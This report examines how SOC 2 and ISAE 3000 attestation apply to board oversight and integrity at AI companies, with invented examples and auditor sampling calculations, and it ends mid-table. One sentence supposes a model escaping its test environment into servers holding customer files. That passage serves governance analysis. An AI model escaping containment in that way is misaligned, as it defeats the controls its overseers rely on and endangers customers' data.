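# Voluntary attestation and board oversight in the governance of AI companies

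## What attestation is and what AI companies are asked to attest

Attestation is a paid service in which an independent accountant examines a stated subject matter and formally reports on whether it meets stated criteria. The audit of annual accounts is a similar and much better-known service, but demand for reports on other matters, such as cybersecurity and sustainability, has been growing. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

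Business customers ask AI companies for attestation, and governments have begun to do so too. Customers ask for a SOC 2 report, an American form of attestation that deals mainly with the security of customers' data and systems but also covers the conduct of the company's leaders and board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a White House accord of September 2026 in which six companies promised outside checks on their safety controls and a board committee to receive the results.

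Much of what these customers and officials want an auditor to confirm is about people more than technology. They want confirmation that leaders act with integrity, that a board independent of management oversees them, and that someone is held accountable when a control fails. An AI company can easily write such claims, for example "our board reviews every major model release", but they are hard to test.

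### Parties and elements

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard that accountants follow when they give assurance on anything other than past financial results. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties. In the example, the company is responsible for how its board works and makes the claim about it, the auditor tests the claim, and the readers rely on the result. Those readers might be a hospital that wants to buy the model, an insurer or a shareholder. American auditors must ask the company to put its claim in writing, according to *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* in the Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS, a professional handbook.

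In practice the roles overlap. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the reader can also be inside the company. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, treats the managers who run an operation and the board that answers for the whole organisation as separate parties, so a board can be the reader of a report on its own managers. This helps little in the example, where the board's own conduct is at issue and the people who most need the report are outside the company.

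The engagement has four elements: subject matter, criteria, evidence and opinion. The subject matter here is what the board did about model releases during a period such as calendar year 2026. Governance is an accepted subject for such engagements, and one of the sample claims in ISAE 3000 is "ABC's governance structure conformed with XYZ criteria during the period".

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are "reliable" if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. The published sentence falls well short of this because it doesn't specify which releases are major, whether the review must come before the release, or whether one slide in a quarterly presentation counts as a review. An auditable version might require the full board to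 receive the safety team's written assessment and record a decision in its minutes before the company offers customers any model that crosses a named threshold in its tests of dangerous capabilities.

But whoever writes the criteria also decides what the audit can find. The company could set the threshold so high that no model crossed it in 2026. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text offers some protection, because it treats criteria that a company designs for the occasion as unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers. It also allows an auditor deciding whether to take the job to consider who chose the criteria and how much room for bias they leave. These assessments are matters of professional judgement, so a company that wants a favourable threshold can look for a lenient auditor.

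A careful auditor would take the list of releases from the engineering records instead of the board secretary's files, look for a dated assessment and a board minute for each release, and interview some of the directors. The auditor would also ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Most of this evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. Minutes, for example, are good evidence that the board met and recorded a decision, but not that the directors understood what they were reading.

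The opinion is the auditor's written conclusion. Suppose the company released twelve models that met the definition and the auditor finds minutes for only eleven. Auditors call the twelfth an exception. If it is material, meaning important enough to affect a reader's decision, but the problem is limited to that release, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, saying that the board reviewed the releases "except for" that one. If the auditor found minutes for only four of the twelve, they would probably give an adverse opinion, which means they concluded that the claim is wrong. If the company withholds the minutes, the auditor must qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign. The opinion covers only the past, and the auditor has no duty to keep checking after the date of the report, so a clean opinion in December gives a customer no information about a model released in January.

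### Certification, evaluation and other neighbours

People who write technical standards use "attestation" more broadly than accountants do. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data project, gives their definition, which covers any statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. Certification is one kind of attestation in this sense, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international association of accreditation bodies, defines it that way. The accountants' narrower sense is more useful for AI companies because a SOC 2 report and a certificate are different documents from different professions.

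| Form of scrutiny | Who carries it out | What a reader would learn about the board's review of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The company | The company's own account, in whatever detail it chooses to publish |
| Attestation | An independent accountant | An opinion on whether the reviews met stated criteria over a stated period or at a stated date |
| Certification | An authorised certification body | That the company meets a standard, which may or may not require the board to review releases |
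| Model evaluation | Company staff, an outside laboratory or a government institute | Nothing about the board, but a good deal about what the model can do |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Whether the board did what the law requires, if any law does |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants one has to go to a separate certification body.

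Model evaluation is the kind of check that AI companies know best, and the one that outsiders most often mistake for an audit of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that outside assessments up to December 2025 dealt predominantly with what models can do and, increasingly, with what they tend to do. Assessors paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, and most had no more access than an ordinary user. Good test results do not guarantee good governance, or the reverse, since a model may do well in every test although the board never met to discuss it, and a conscientious board may spend a day on the release of a model that nobody has tested properly.

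Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. This work is evaluation, since the testers study the model and not the board. An inspector would have a legal right to see the board's minutes. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing of AI companies themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They favor having private auditors do the work while public authorities set the rules for auditors and punish negligent ones.

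Some AI researchers use the word "assurance" differently from accountants. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for constructive scrutiny of both processes and results throughout an AI system's life, and reserves "audit" for a check after the fact with punitive connotations. Accountants use "assurance" to mean the confidence a reader can take from an auditor's conclusion, which comes in degrees.

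### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the board reviewed every major release in 2026 in accordance with the criteria." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the board failed to do so."

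Reasonable assurance takes considerably more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor might question the board's secretary, read the policy and compare the number of releases with the number of board papers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also study the controls behind the company's record of releases and reviews, and do more than ask questions to confirm that those controls exist. A limited assurance report must include a statement that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. However, a company that advertises its governance as "independently assured" may not tell its customers which level it bought.

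CAMICO, an insurer of American accounting firms, defines an "examination" as the engagement in which the auditor obtains reasonable assurance. American accountants also sell reviews, which give limited assurance, and agreed-upon procedures, in which the auditor carries out listed steps and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. For example, such a report might state that the auditor read the minutes of ten meetings and found a model release on the agenda of seven. The reader would then decide whether that is good enough.

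Even reasonable assurance is not certain, because auditors test samples and rely on judgement. It is also less likely to catch lies than mistakes. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a scale of assurance levels for AI companies, expect audits at the two lowest levels to detect some errors but to be less likely to detect intentional deception, such as minutes written after the event. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot solve the problem by offering the cheaper level. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, recommends ISAE 3000 as the framework for claims about AI but concedes that the AI-specific methods to go with it are still maturing.

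### Independent auditors and independent directors

An auditor's opinion is useful only if the auditor was free to reach a different one. The accountants' international code of ethics therefore requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. It lists five kinds of threat to independence. An AI company's auditor may want to keep a lucrative client (self-interest), may have designed the release procedure being audited (self-review), may have lobbied for the company (advocacy), may have become friendly with its managers over the years (familiarity), or may fear a lawsuit or dismissal (intimidation). An auditor who cannot reduce such a threat to an acceptable level must decline the work.

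Self-interest is the hardest of these to remove while the company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an audit firm that specialises in them will start out dependent on a few clients too.

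A board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees management. Shareholders usually elect its members, and the chief executive is often one of them. An independent director is a board member with no management duties and no ties that would compromise their judgement of management, which would normally rule out a recent executive or the owner of a major supplier. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the full board gives a particular task, such as dealing with the auditors or overseeing safety. A committee may have the power to take decisions or only to advise.

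An independent director is less independent than an auditor. The director is independent of the company's managers, but sits on its board, owes duties to the company and often holds its shares. This limited independence still matters because, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* puts it, management should not be the only party to decide whether its own controls work.

The claim "our board reviews every major model release" can be true of very different companies. At one, a committee of independent directors reads the safety assessment a week before the release and can stop it. At another, the board learns about the model in a meeting chaired by the chief executive, after customers already have it. An auditor could honestly confirm the claim at both companies unless the criteria specify who reviews releases, when, and with what power.

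### Why companies volunteer, and how voluntary it is

The most immediate reason for a company to seek attestation is customer demand. Large buyers send their suppliers questionnaires about security and risk, and a supplier can answer many of the questions with one report or certificate. Aprio (2026), an American accounting firm, advertises its AI governance certificates as support for bids and security reviews. Because Aprio sells these certificates, its advertising is better evidence of what it thinks buyers want than of how often a certificate wins a contract.

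Insurers and investors have their own reasons to ask for attestation. Some insurers don't cover harm from AI at all because they cannot price it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers the data to price it, lower developers' cost of capital and let careful developers prove that they are careful. This is a forecast, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or set standards for insuring it. Still, the market is moving in that direction. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

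Another motive is to forestall regulation, though companies seldom admit it. They can cite a working private scheme as an argument against a public one. The incentive was clear on the day of the accord, when President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

"Voluntary" covers several degrees of pressure. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, counts an attestation as voluntary if no contract, law or regulation requires it. By that test, a SOC 2 report stops being voluntary once a bank requires it in a purchase contract. The company can still refuse, but it would lose the sale. How much pressure this puts on the company depends on each side's bargaining power. A start-up with three customers will do as the bank asks, while a developer whose model the bank's staff badly want can probably negotiate.

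Customers also ask for attestation only about what concerns them. The bank wants to know that its data are safe and that the service will stay up. It has little reason to pay an auditor to examine whether the developer should have trained its next model at all, and the auditor can give a clean opinion on everything the bank asked about without examining that question.

### When an attestation could change a decision

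An attestation will probably not change a company's decision to train or release a model unless it meets four conditions.

1. The criteria reach that decision. Criteria for the board's review of releases do not cover the start of a training run, or a model that the company's own staff use for months before any customer sees it.
2. The auditor can test the evidence. A dated decision, with the papers that the directors had in front of them, allows a test. A director's recollection that the board "takes safety seriously" does not.
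3. The auditor is free to report failure. The company cannot cut off access when the findings turn bad, the auditor can afford to lose the client, and the people who rely on the report get to read the unwelcome parts.
4. Failure costs the company something, whether a contract, insurance cover, a fine or the board's permission to go ahead. A company that expects to lose more from a month's delay than from a qualified opinion has every reason to accept the qualified opinion and release the model.

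## What SOC 2 requires on integrity, board oversight and accountability

SOC 2 has five short criteria for leaders and boards, CC1.1 to CC1.5, which cover integrity, board oversight, organisation, competence and accountability. They apply in every SOC 2 report, even when the customer who asked for it cares only about data security.

### Origins in the COSO framework

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) took these five criteria from a general framework for internal control, the processes a company's board, managers and staff use to try to ensure it meets its objectives. The framework comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body founded in 1985. The AICPA is one of the five professional associations that sponsor COSO, according to a COSO press release (2026).

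The 2013 version of COSO's framework has 17 principles, and the first five describe the control environment. In September 2016 the AICPA proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and for audits of cyber risk management, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) contains the criteria it adopted, with minor later changes. Criteria CC1.1 to CC1.5 are COSO's Principles 1 to 5, in the same order. The AICPA added criteria on more technical matters, such as who can log in to a system and how the company approves changes to it.

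A company chooses which of the five SOC 2 categories its report will cover. Whatever it chooses, the auditor applies a set of common criteria, which includes CC1.1 to CC1.5. If the report covers only security, the auditor applies no other criteria.

American auditors do not have to decide for themselves whether the trust services criteria are suitable. Under their professional standards, criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a body that the AICPA's council has designated, and the committee that wrote the trust services criteria is such a body. Auditors can therefore use a phrase like "a commitment to integrity" even though it might fail the usual test of reliability, which is whether two auditors would apply it in the same way.

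### Integrity (CC1.1)

CC1.1 requires a company to demonstrate "a commitment to integrity and ethical values". The AICPA lists five points of focus under this criterion. Directors and managers show by their instructions and behaviour that integrity matters, which accountants call the tone at the top. The company has written standards of conduct that its staff and suppliers understand. It checks whether people keep to them and deals with breaches promptly and consistently. It also considers contractors and vendors' employees in demonstrating this commitment, a point the AICPA added to COSO's four.

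The tone at the top is the most important of these and the hardest to establish from documents. One example of what companies offer instead comes from METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), which covers the platform it uses to test models, lists five controls for CC1.1: background checks on new employees, a code of conduct that employees acknowledge when they join, confidentiality agreements for employees and for contractors, and yearly performance reviews.

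These are sensible personnel procedures that an auditor can check, but none is specifically about the chief executive or the directors. If a chief executive misled the board about a safety test, that would be a failure of integrity, but an auditor who looked only at controls like these would have no particular reason to discover it.

### Board independence and expertise (CC1.2)

Under CC1.2, the board must show that it is independent from management and must oversee how the company develops and operates its internal control. The points of focus describe directors who identify and accept their oversight responsibilities, work out what skills the board needs to ask senior managers "probing questions", and periodically check that it has them. They also describe a board with "sufficient members" who are independent and objective, which can fill gaps in its expertise with a subcommittee or consultants.

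The AICPA does not specify how many independent directors are sufficient, and its glossary has no entry for "independent". Auditors might disagree about whether one independent director on a board of nine is enough. CC1.2 also does not require the independent directors to hold a majority, meet without the chief executive, or have the power to stop a model release.

The point about filling gaps in expertise covers only the five SOC 2 categories, so a board with a good security specialist could satisfy it even if none of its members understood how the company trains its models.

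Directors can only oversee what they hear about, so some of the other common criteria also matter. Under CC2.2, managers and directors exchange the information each needs, and staff have a separate channel, such as a whistle-blower hotline, in case the normal ones fail. A point of focus under CC2.3 is that the board receives relevant results from outside assessments. Under CC4.2, the company reports deficiencies in its controls to the people who can correct them, including senior management and the board "as appropriate". Whoever decides what is appropriate has considerable discretion, and in most companies that will be management.

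METR's report lists three controls for CC1.2: senior management briefs the board on cybersecurity and privacy risk at least once a year, the directors have enough expertise to oversee information security, and the board includes independent directors. These are reasonable controls for a small nonprofit that wants to protect confidential data. They also show how little a company needs to write down, since a board could meet the first control with one agenda item a year.

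### Structure, competence and accountability (CC1.3 to CC1.5)

CC1.3 requires management to set up reporting lines and assign authority, with oversight from the board. Its points of focus include separating duties where necessary so that, for example, the engineer who writes a change to the system does not also approve it. CC1.4 requires a commitment to hiring, training and keeping competent people, and its points of focus include background checks and succession planning.

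CC1.5 requires the company to hold individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities. In the AICPA's description, managers and directors set performance measures and rewards that reflect both conduct and results, over the short and long term. They check that these incentives still encourage people to carry out their control duties. They also evaluate and adjust the pressures created by the company's targets, and reward or discipline people based on their performance.

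Suppose a head of engineering gets a bonus if a model ships by the end of June, and also signs off the security tests the model has to pass first. CC1.5 gives an auditor good grounds to ask whether anyone noticed the conflict and changed the bonus or gave the sign-off to someone else. An auditor who took the point about pressure seriously could ask awkward questions at any company racing its competitors to release models.

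However, CC1.5 covers accountability only for "internal control responsibilities", such as an engineer's responsibility to complete a required code review. It gives the company a reason to enforce its existing rules but does not supply a rule about training models. An executive who is authorized to train a risky model and decides to do so has therefore not failed in an internal control responsibility, unless the company already has a control that governs the decision.

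### How much the criteria leave to judgement

In a SOC 2 engagement, the criteria are binding but the points of focus are not. Under paragraph .04 of the criteria, using them "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Management may adapt or replace a point that does not suit the company. A company and its auditor can therefore skip the point about excessive pressure, which is probably the most relevant one to AI companies.

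In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but not the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). EY's list of the main changes includes none on integrity or accountability. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the remaining task is to decide whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria.

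There is a good case for the flexibility, because the same criteria have to work for a start-up with eight employees and for a company that processes payments for half the banks in a country. A rigid checklist would not suit both. The drawback is that a customer cannot tell from a clean opinion which points the auditor considered. A customer who obtains the full report can partly make up for this by reading the list of controls. A SOC 3 report provides less to go on, because it contains the auditor's opinion but no detailed account of the tests.

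#### Companies without independent directors

Independence from management is part of CC1.2 itself, so a company cannot drop it as it might drop a point of focus. But the AICPA defines "board" broadly, as the individuals who oversee the company's strategic direction and its accountability. In a partnership these may be the general partners, and in a small business just the owner. An owner who also runs the business can hardly be independent from management in any ordinary sense. Baker Tilly reports that the AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors makes some allowance for this, in that smaller and less complex organisations may meet the aims of oversight with a simpler structure.

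A founder-run company with no outside directors can therefore argue that it is small and simple enough for the founder's own oversight to be sufficient. It can strengthen that argument with something that resembles independence, such as an outside adviser who reads the security reports and can challenge the founder about them. Appointing an independent director is the cleanest solution, but it is not always easy for a young company. If the auditor finds none of this sufficient, the company has not met the criterion, and the auditor has to consider how that affects the opinion.

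This is reasonable for a company with ten employees, but neither the definition of a board nor the requirement for "sufficient" independent members includes a size threshold. A frontier developer with thousands of staff could not plausibly call itself small or simple, and an auditor who found no independent directors on its board would have strong grounds to conclude that it failed CC1.2. It would be harder to judge a developer with one or two independent directors.

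### The limit to "the entity's objectives"

COSO's framework can apply to almost any objective a company has, but SOC 2 applies it to a much narrower set. Many of the trust services criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", whose meaning depends on the kind of engagement (paragraph .13). In a SOC 2 engagement, the objectives are to keep the company's commitments to its customers and to meet its system requirements (paragraph .14).

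Commitments are declarations that management makes to customers about how its systems perform, such as a promise to encrypt customers' files or to keep the service running 99.9% of the time. System requirements specify how the system has to work for the company to keep those commitments and comply with relevant laws and industry guidelines.

CC1.3 and CC1.5 refer to "the pursuit of objectives". CC1.1 and CC1.2 omit the phrase, so one could argue that they cover integrity and board oversight in general, but the argument is weak. CC1.2 concerns oversight of "internal control", which the AICPA defines as a process for achieving objectives. The auditor's opinion is also limited to the organization's objectives. METR's auditor concluded that METR had suitably designed controls for meeting its service commitments and system requirements, and every commitment that METR lists is about security: access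 rights, intrusion detection, vulnerability scans, incident procedures, encryption, and the retention and disposal of data. METR exists to assess catastrophic risk, but its SOC 2 report was never meant to evaluate those assessments and contains no opinion on their quality.

A SOC 2 report also covers a particular system, not the whole company. OpenAI tells customers that its 2025 report covers ChatGPT's business products and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. A model still in training, with no customers, is not obviously part of either.

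These omissions are consistent with the AICPA's own test for completeness. Under that test, criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's intended readers. Those readers are mainly customers and business partners, and do not include people who might be harmed by a model they never bought.

### A clean report and a silent board

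An imaginary developer sells access to its models to 4,000 businesses. Six of its nine directors are independent, and one of those six used to run security at a bank. The board hears a report on cybersecurity every quarter. The company has a code of conduct, a whistle-blower hotline and a bonus scheme that penalises managers who ignore security rules. It promises customers that it will encrypt their data, keep it out of training, and report any breach within 72 hours.

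The company is about to train a much larger model. Its researchers have warned in a memo that the model may be able to help people build biological weapons, and that they do not know how to test for this reliably. The memo goes no further than the chief executive, and the board never discusses it.

This company could almost certainly get a clean SOC 2 report. It has a code of conduct and enforces it, so it meets CC1.1. Most of its directors are independent and they oversee the controls that protect customers' data, so it meets CC1.2. It holds people accountable for their control duties, as CC1.5 requires, and no control required anyone to take the memo to the board. None of the company's three promises to customers depends on what is in the memo.

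An auditor would have some grounds to object, because a board that never hears about the company's largest risk exercises little oversight in the everyday sense, and a chief executive who withholds a memo about that risk sets a poor tone at the top. But the auditor would also need to connect the failure to inform the board to a commitment or a system requirement, and here there is no such connection.

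SOC 2 can cover some of the risks of training, namely those that threaten customers' data or the service. If the memo had warned that the model might get out of its test environment and into the servers that hold customers' files, the risk would be a security risk to the system covered by the SOC 2 report. CC3.2 would then require the company to identify and analyse it, and the board's ignorance of it would count against the company under CC1.2.

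### Would a published safety framework count?

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose the imaginary developer publishes one promising that the board will review a risk assessment before every large training run. The board is now breaking a public promise. Does that change the outcome?

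There is some support for treating an AI company's published safety framework as a service commitment or system requirement under SOC 2. The AICPA defines commitments to include published statements as well as contracts, and system requirements to include the guidelines of industry groups. EY encourages companies to consider whether the control frameworks they have adopted could count as either, and whether they need to disclose them in their reports. A company that included its safety framework probably could not just link to it, since EY notes that referring readers to descriptions published elsewhere is often insufficient.

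The obstacles are larger, though. EY's example is a cybersecurity framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which fits easily into the security category. A commitment in the AICPA's sense is a declaration to customers about the performance of a system that serves them, whereas a promise that directors will read a risk assessment before a training run is made to the world and concerns the board's conduct. Such a promise does not fit naturally under security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Management also writes the description of the system and states its principal commitments there, so the company makes the first decision about what to include.

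Most likely, part of the framework comes into scope. A promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft is a security promise, and it could well belong in the report if the weights are stored on systems that also serve customers. The promise about the board's review would probably stay out of scope.

A large customer could improve the odds by writing the promise into its contract, because commitments to individual customers also count. Wording the clause as a condition of the service would help, for example by saying that the developer will not move the customer to a new model until the board has reviewed the model's risk assessment. That would cover the release of a model to the customer but not the decision to train it. A law requiring the board's review could also create a system requirement. But according to paragraph .12, auditors generally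 do not use these criteria to report on compliance with laws, so a clean SOC 2 report would be poor evidence that the company had obeyed that law.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

In February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), guidance that adapts all 17 COSO principles to generative AI and proposes no new framework. Its five authors are three academics, an EY employee and a Meta employee. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own work, and its examples include a tool that extracts clauses from contracts and an agent that reconciles accounts.

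| COSO principle and SOC 2 criterion | Advice for organisations that use generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Integrity (CC1.1) | A policy on acceptable use that names prohibited data, such as health records, and sets limits on unfair or unlawful uses |
| 2. Board oversight (CC1.2) | Visibility for the board into how the organisation uses AI and what the risks are |
| 3. Structure (CC1.3) | A named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and responsibility for the outcome |
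| 4. Competence (CC1.4) | Continuing training to suit each role, and possibly new recruits who understand AI in audit, compliance and risk teams |
| 5. Accountability (CC1.5) | Performance objectives that take account of results with AI, and clear consequences for misuse or negligent oversight |

The guidance is more specific about boards than CC1.2 is. Emett and colleagues suggest that a committee receive regular reports on the spread of AI in the organisation, risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses, and pass relevant information to the board. Oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections. If the imaginary developer's directors had had these powers over training runs, and had used them, they would have seen the memo.

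But the suggested committee consists of people from legal, compliance, IT and risk, who would normally report to management, and the advice deals more with what the board can see than with its independence. The passage on accountability lists adoption rates and business growth as possible performance objectives, alongside accuracy and safety, but omits COSO's own point about excessive pressure. A manager with targets for both adoption and safety is under the sort of pressure that directors are meant to examine under CC1.5.

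The guidance does not change SOC 2, and an AI developer can ignore it and still get a clean report. It may still affect developers through their customers. Emett and colleagues warn that an organisation that buys AI from a vendor has limited information about the training data and changes to the model, and suggest it may need the vendor to give notice of such changes. A bank that took this advice would ask the developer for a contract clause requiring that notice. Once the developer agreed, the clause would be a commitment, and an auditor could test whether the developer kept it.

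### The AICPA's proposals of October and November 2026

In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, complained that the AICPA had not acted on AI. Two months later the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer necessary and add requirements in areas that need more attention. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and automated decisions.

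The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier.

Umesh mentions no change to what SOC 2 requires of boards. The new material on AI also consists of points of focus, and if the AICPA keeps the rule in paragraph .04, a company can meet the criteria without addressing every one of them. The "AI governance" addition could still be useful if auditors read it as a reason to ask what the board knows about the company's models. Most of the other additions are about threats to a working system, such as an attacker who corrupts its data, and fit within the existing purpose of SOC 2.

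A change in the structure of the criteria may matter as much. The current criteria also apply to other kinds of engagement, such as reports on a manufacturer's supply chain, so they use the broad phrase "the entity's objectives". In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the new criteria to be specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3. The AICPA could then replace the phrase with a direct reference to service commitments and system requirements, which would make the limit easier to see without changing it.

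In November the AICPA proposed a second revision, this time to the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria govern what management discloses about the system and its principal commitments, so they are the obvious place to require a developer to state whether it counts its published safety framework as a commitment. Such a rule would not force the imaginary developer's board to discuss the memo, but a customer reading the report would at least know that the auditor had not checked whether the board had done so.

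## How auditors test governance criteria, and how the testing fails

In a Type 2 examination, the company first describes its system and controls, and its managers sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period. The auditor then tests the controls and gives an opinion. The report contains the opinion, the description, the assertion, and a long list of controls with the auditor's test and result for each.

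Two American standards govern this work. AT-C 105 covers all attestation engagements, and AT-C 205 covers examinations of a company's claim. Under AT-C 205, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance, according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. The AICPA has proposed revisions to its attestation standards, but they would not take effect until June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. AI companies that buy a SOC 2 report in the next two years will probably get one under the current rules.

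### Inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance

Auditors test controls in four basic ways. Suppose one of a company's controls requires the head of security to report to the board every quarter. The auditor can ask the head of security and the directors whether this happens (inquiry), sit in on a meeting (observation), or read the minutes and the papers sent to the directors (inspection). The auditor can also recalculate the quarter's figures from the raw log of security incidents and compare them with the figures the directors saw (reperformance).

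Inquiry takes the least work of these methods, but its evidence is the weakest because the person who answers often has an interest in the answer. Auditors use it to learn how a control is supposed to work, then look for stronger evidence. Reperformance usually gives the strongest evidence, and in this example it could reveal that management gave the board an overly favorable account. But it works only on the parts of governance that follow a rule, such as counting the incidents for a board paper, and not on the board's discussion of that paper.

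### A worked example

Halden is an invented company that sells access to its AI models. It has 600 employees, six of them senior executives, and a board of seven directors, four of whom it describes as independent. Its SOC 2 report covers security during calendar year 2026.

#### Integrity

Halden's first control is that every employee signs a code of conduct. The auditor takes a list of employees from the payroll system, because a list of signers would leave out anyone who hadn't signed. The auditor picks 25 names at random and asks for their signed codes. A signature is good evidence that Halden gave the employee the code and that the employee accepted it on a certain date. It is hardly any evidence that the employee read the code, and no evidence that the employee follows it.

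Disciplinary records are more informative because they show what Halden did when somebody broke the rules. Suppose the records for 2026 contain nine cases. In one, Halden dismissed an engineer for copying customers' data to a personal laptop. In another, a vice president did the same thing and got a warning. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the auditor should ask for it, because the criterion on integrity calls for the company to deal with breaches consistently.

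The records contain only cases that someone reported and someone else wrote down. A company with no cases may have unusually honest staff, or staff who are afraid to complain. The auditor can compare the records with the log of the whistle-blower hotline and with any lawsuits by former employees. Misconduct by the chief executive is the hardest to find this way, especially if the people who keep the records report to the chief executive.

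#### Board oversight

The auditor would start with the board's charter, which sets out its duties and powers. Halden's charter lets the directors hire their own technical advisers at the company's expense. The charter is evidence that they have this power, but the auditor would need an invoice or an adviser's report to establish that they had ever used it.

Directors' business ties are fairly easy to test. Halden asks each director to fill in a yearly questionnaire about their business interests, and the auditor can compare the answers with public company registers and Halden's payments to suppliers. If these records showed that one of the four independent directors owned 30% of a data-labelling firm to which Halden paid $4 million in 2026, no reasonable auditor would ignore it. But the records would not reveal a director's long friendship with the chief executive, or hope of an executive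 job next year.

Auditors find it much harder to establish whether the directors challenged management. Suppose the head of security's report to the board proposed leaving a flaw in access controls unrepaired until after a product launch, and the minutes record only that the board "noted the report". Companies often follow legal advice to keep minutes brief, so the directors could have asked hard questions for an hour or not discussed the proposal at all.

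The auditor can look for traces that a real discussion would probably leave, such as papers sent out a week before the meeting rather than the night before, a director's request for more information that was met, or a proposal that came back to a later meeting in a different form. The auditor can also interview the directors separately and ask each what they thought was the main argument against the delay. If none of the four independent directors can remember one, that suggests the board didn't really discuss it.

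None of this is conclusive, because a board that raised no objections may have received excellent proposals, and directors may ask better questions than usual when an auditor attends a meeting. AT-C 205 allows auditors to use outside specialists, which O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists among its topics. A security specialist could tell the auditor whether the May paper gave directors enough information to object. Auditors are understandably reluctant to say whether the directors should have objected, because that is a question of business judgement.

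#### Accountability

Job descriptions are evidence of who is supposed to run each control. Appraisals are evidence that a manager assessed whether that person did, although many are generous boilerplate. Pay is the best of the three to test because the auditor can recalculate it.

Halden's head of infrastructure has a bonus that depends 60% on launch dates, 30% on revenue and 10% on security. SOC 2 sets no minimum for the security share. But suppose the head of infrastructure missed the security target, and the auditor recalculates the bonus and finds that Halden paid it in full because the chief executive made a discretionary adjustment. The written policy was acceptable, but the company did not apply it, and an auditor who had only read the policy would have missed this.

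At a fast-growing AI company, a senior manager's shares may be worth 20 times the yearly bonus, and their value may depend heavily on the next launch. The auditor can see both amounts. Even if the bonus is correct, the auditor still has to decide whether the board honestly considered the pressure that the bonus and shares create.

### What a sample can rule out

Auditors seldom test every instance of a control that runs often. Halden requires a second engineer to approve each change to its production systems, and it made 10,000 changes in 2026. Suppose 5% of them, or 500 changes, went through without approval. Each randomly chosen change then has a 95% chance of having been approved, so an auditor who tests 25 of them has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no failures.

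To rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample of at least 59 with no failures. If the rate were 5%, a sample of 59 would have no failures about 4.8% of the time (0.95^59), and 59 is the smallest sample for which that probability is below 5%. If the auditor is prepared to accept one failure, the minimum sample is 93.

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 random samples contain no failure | Clean samples needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence |
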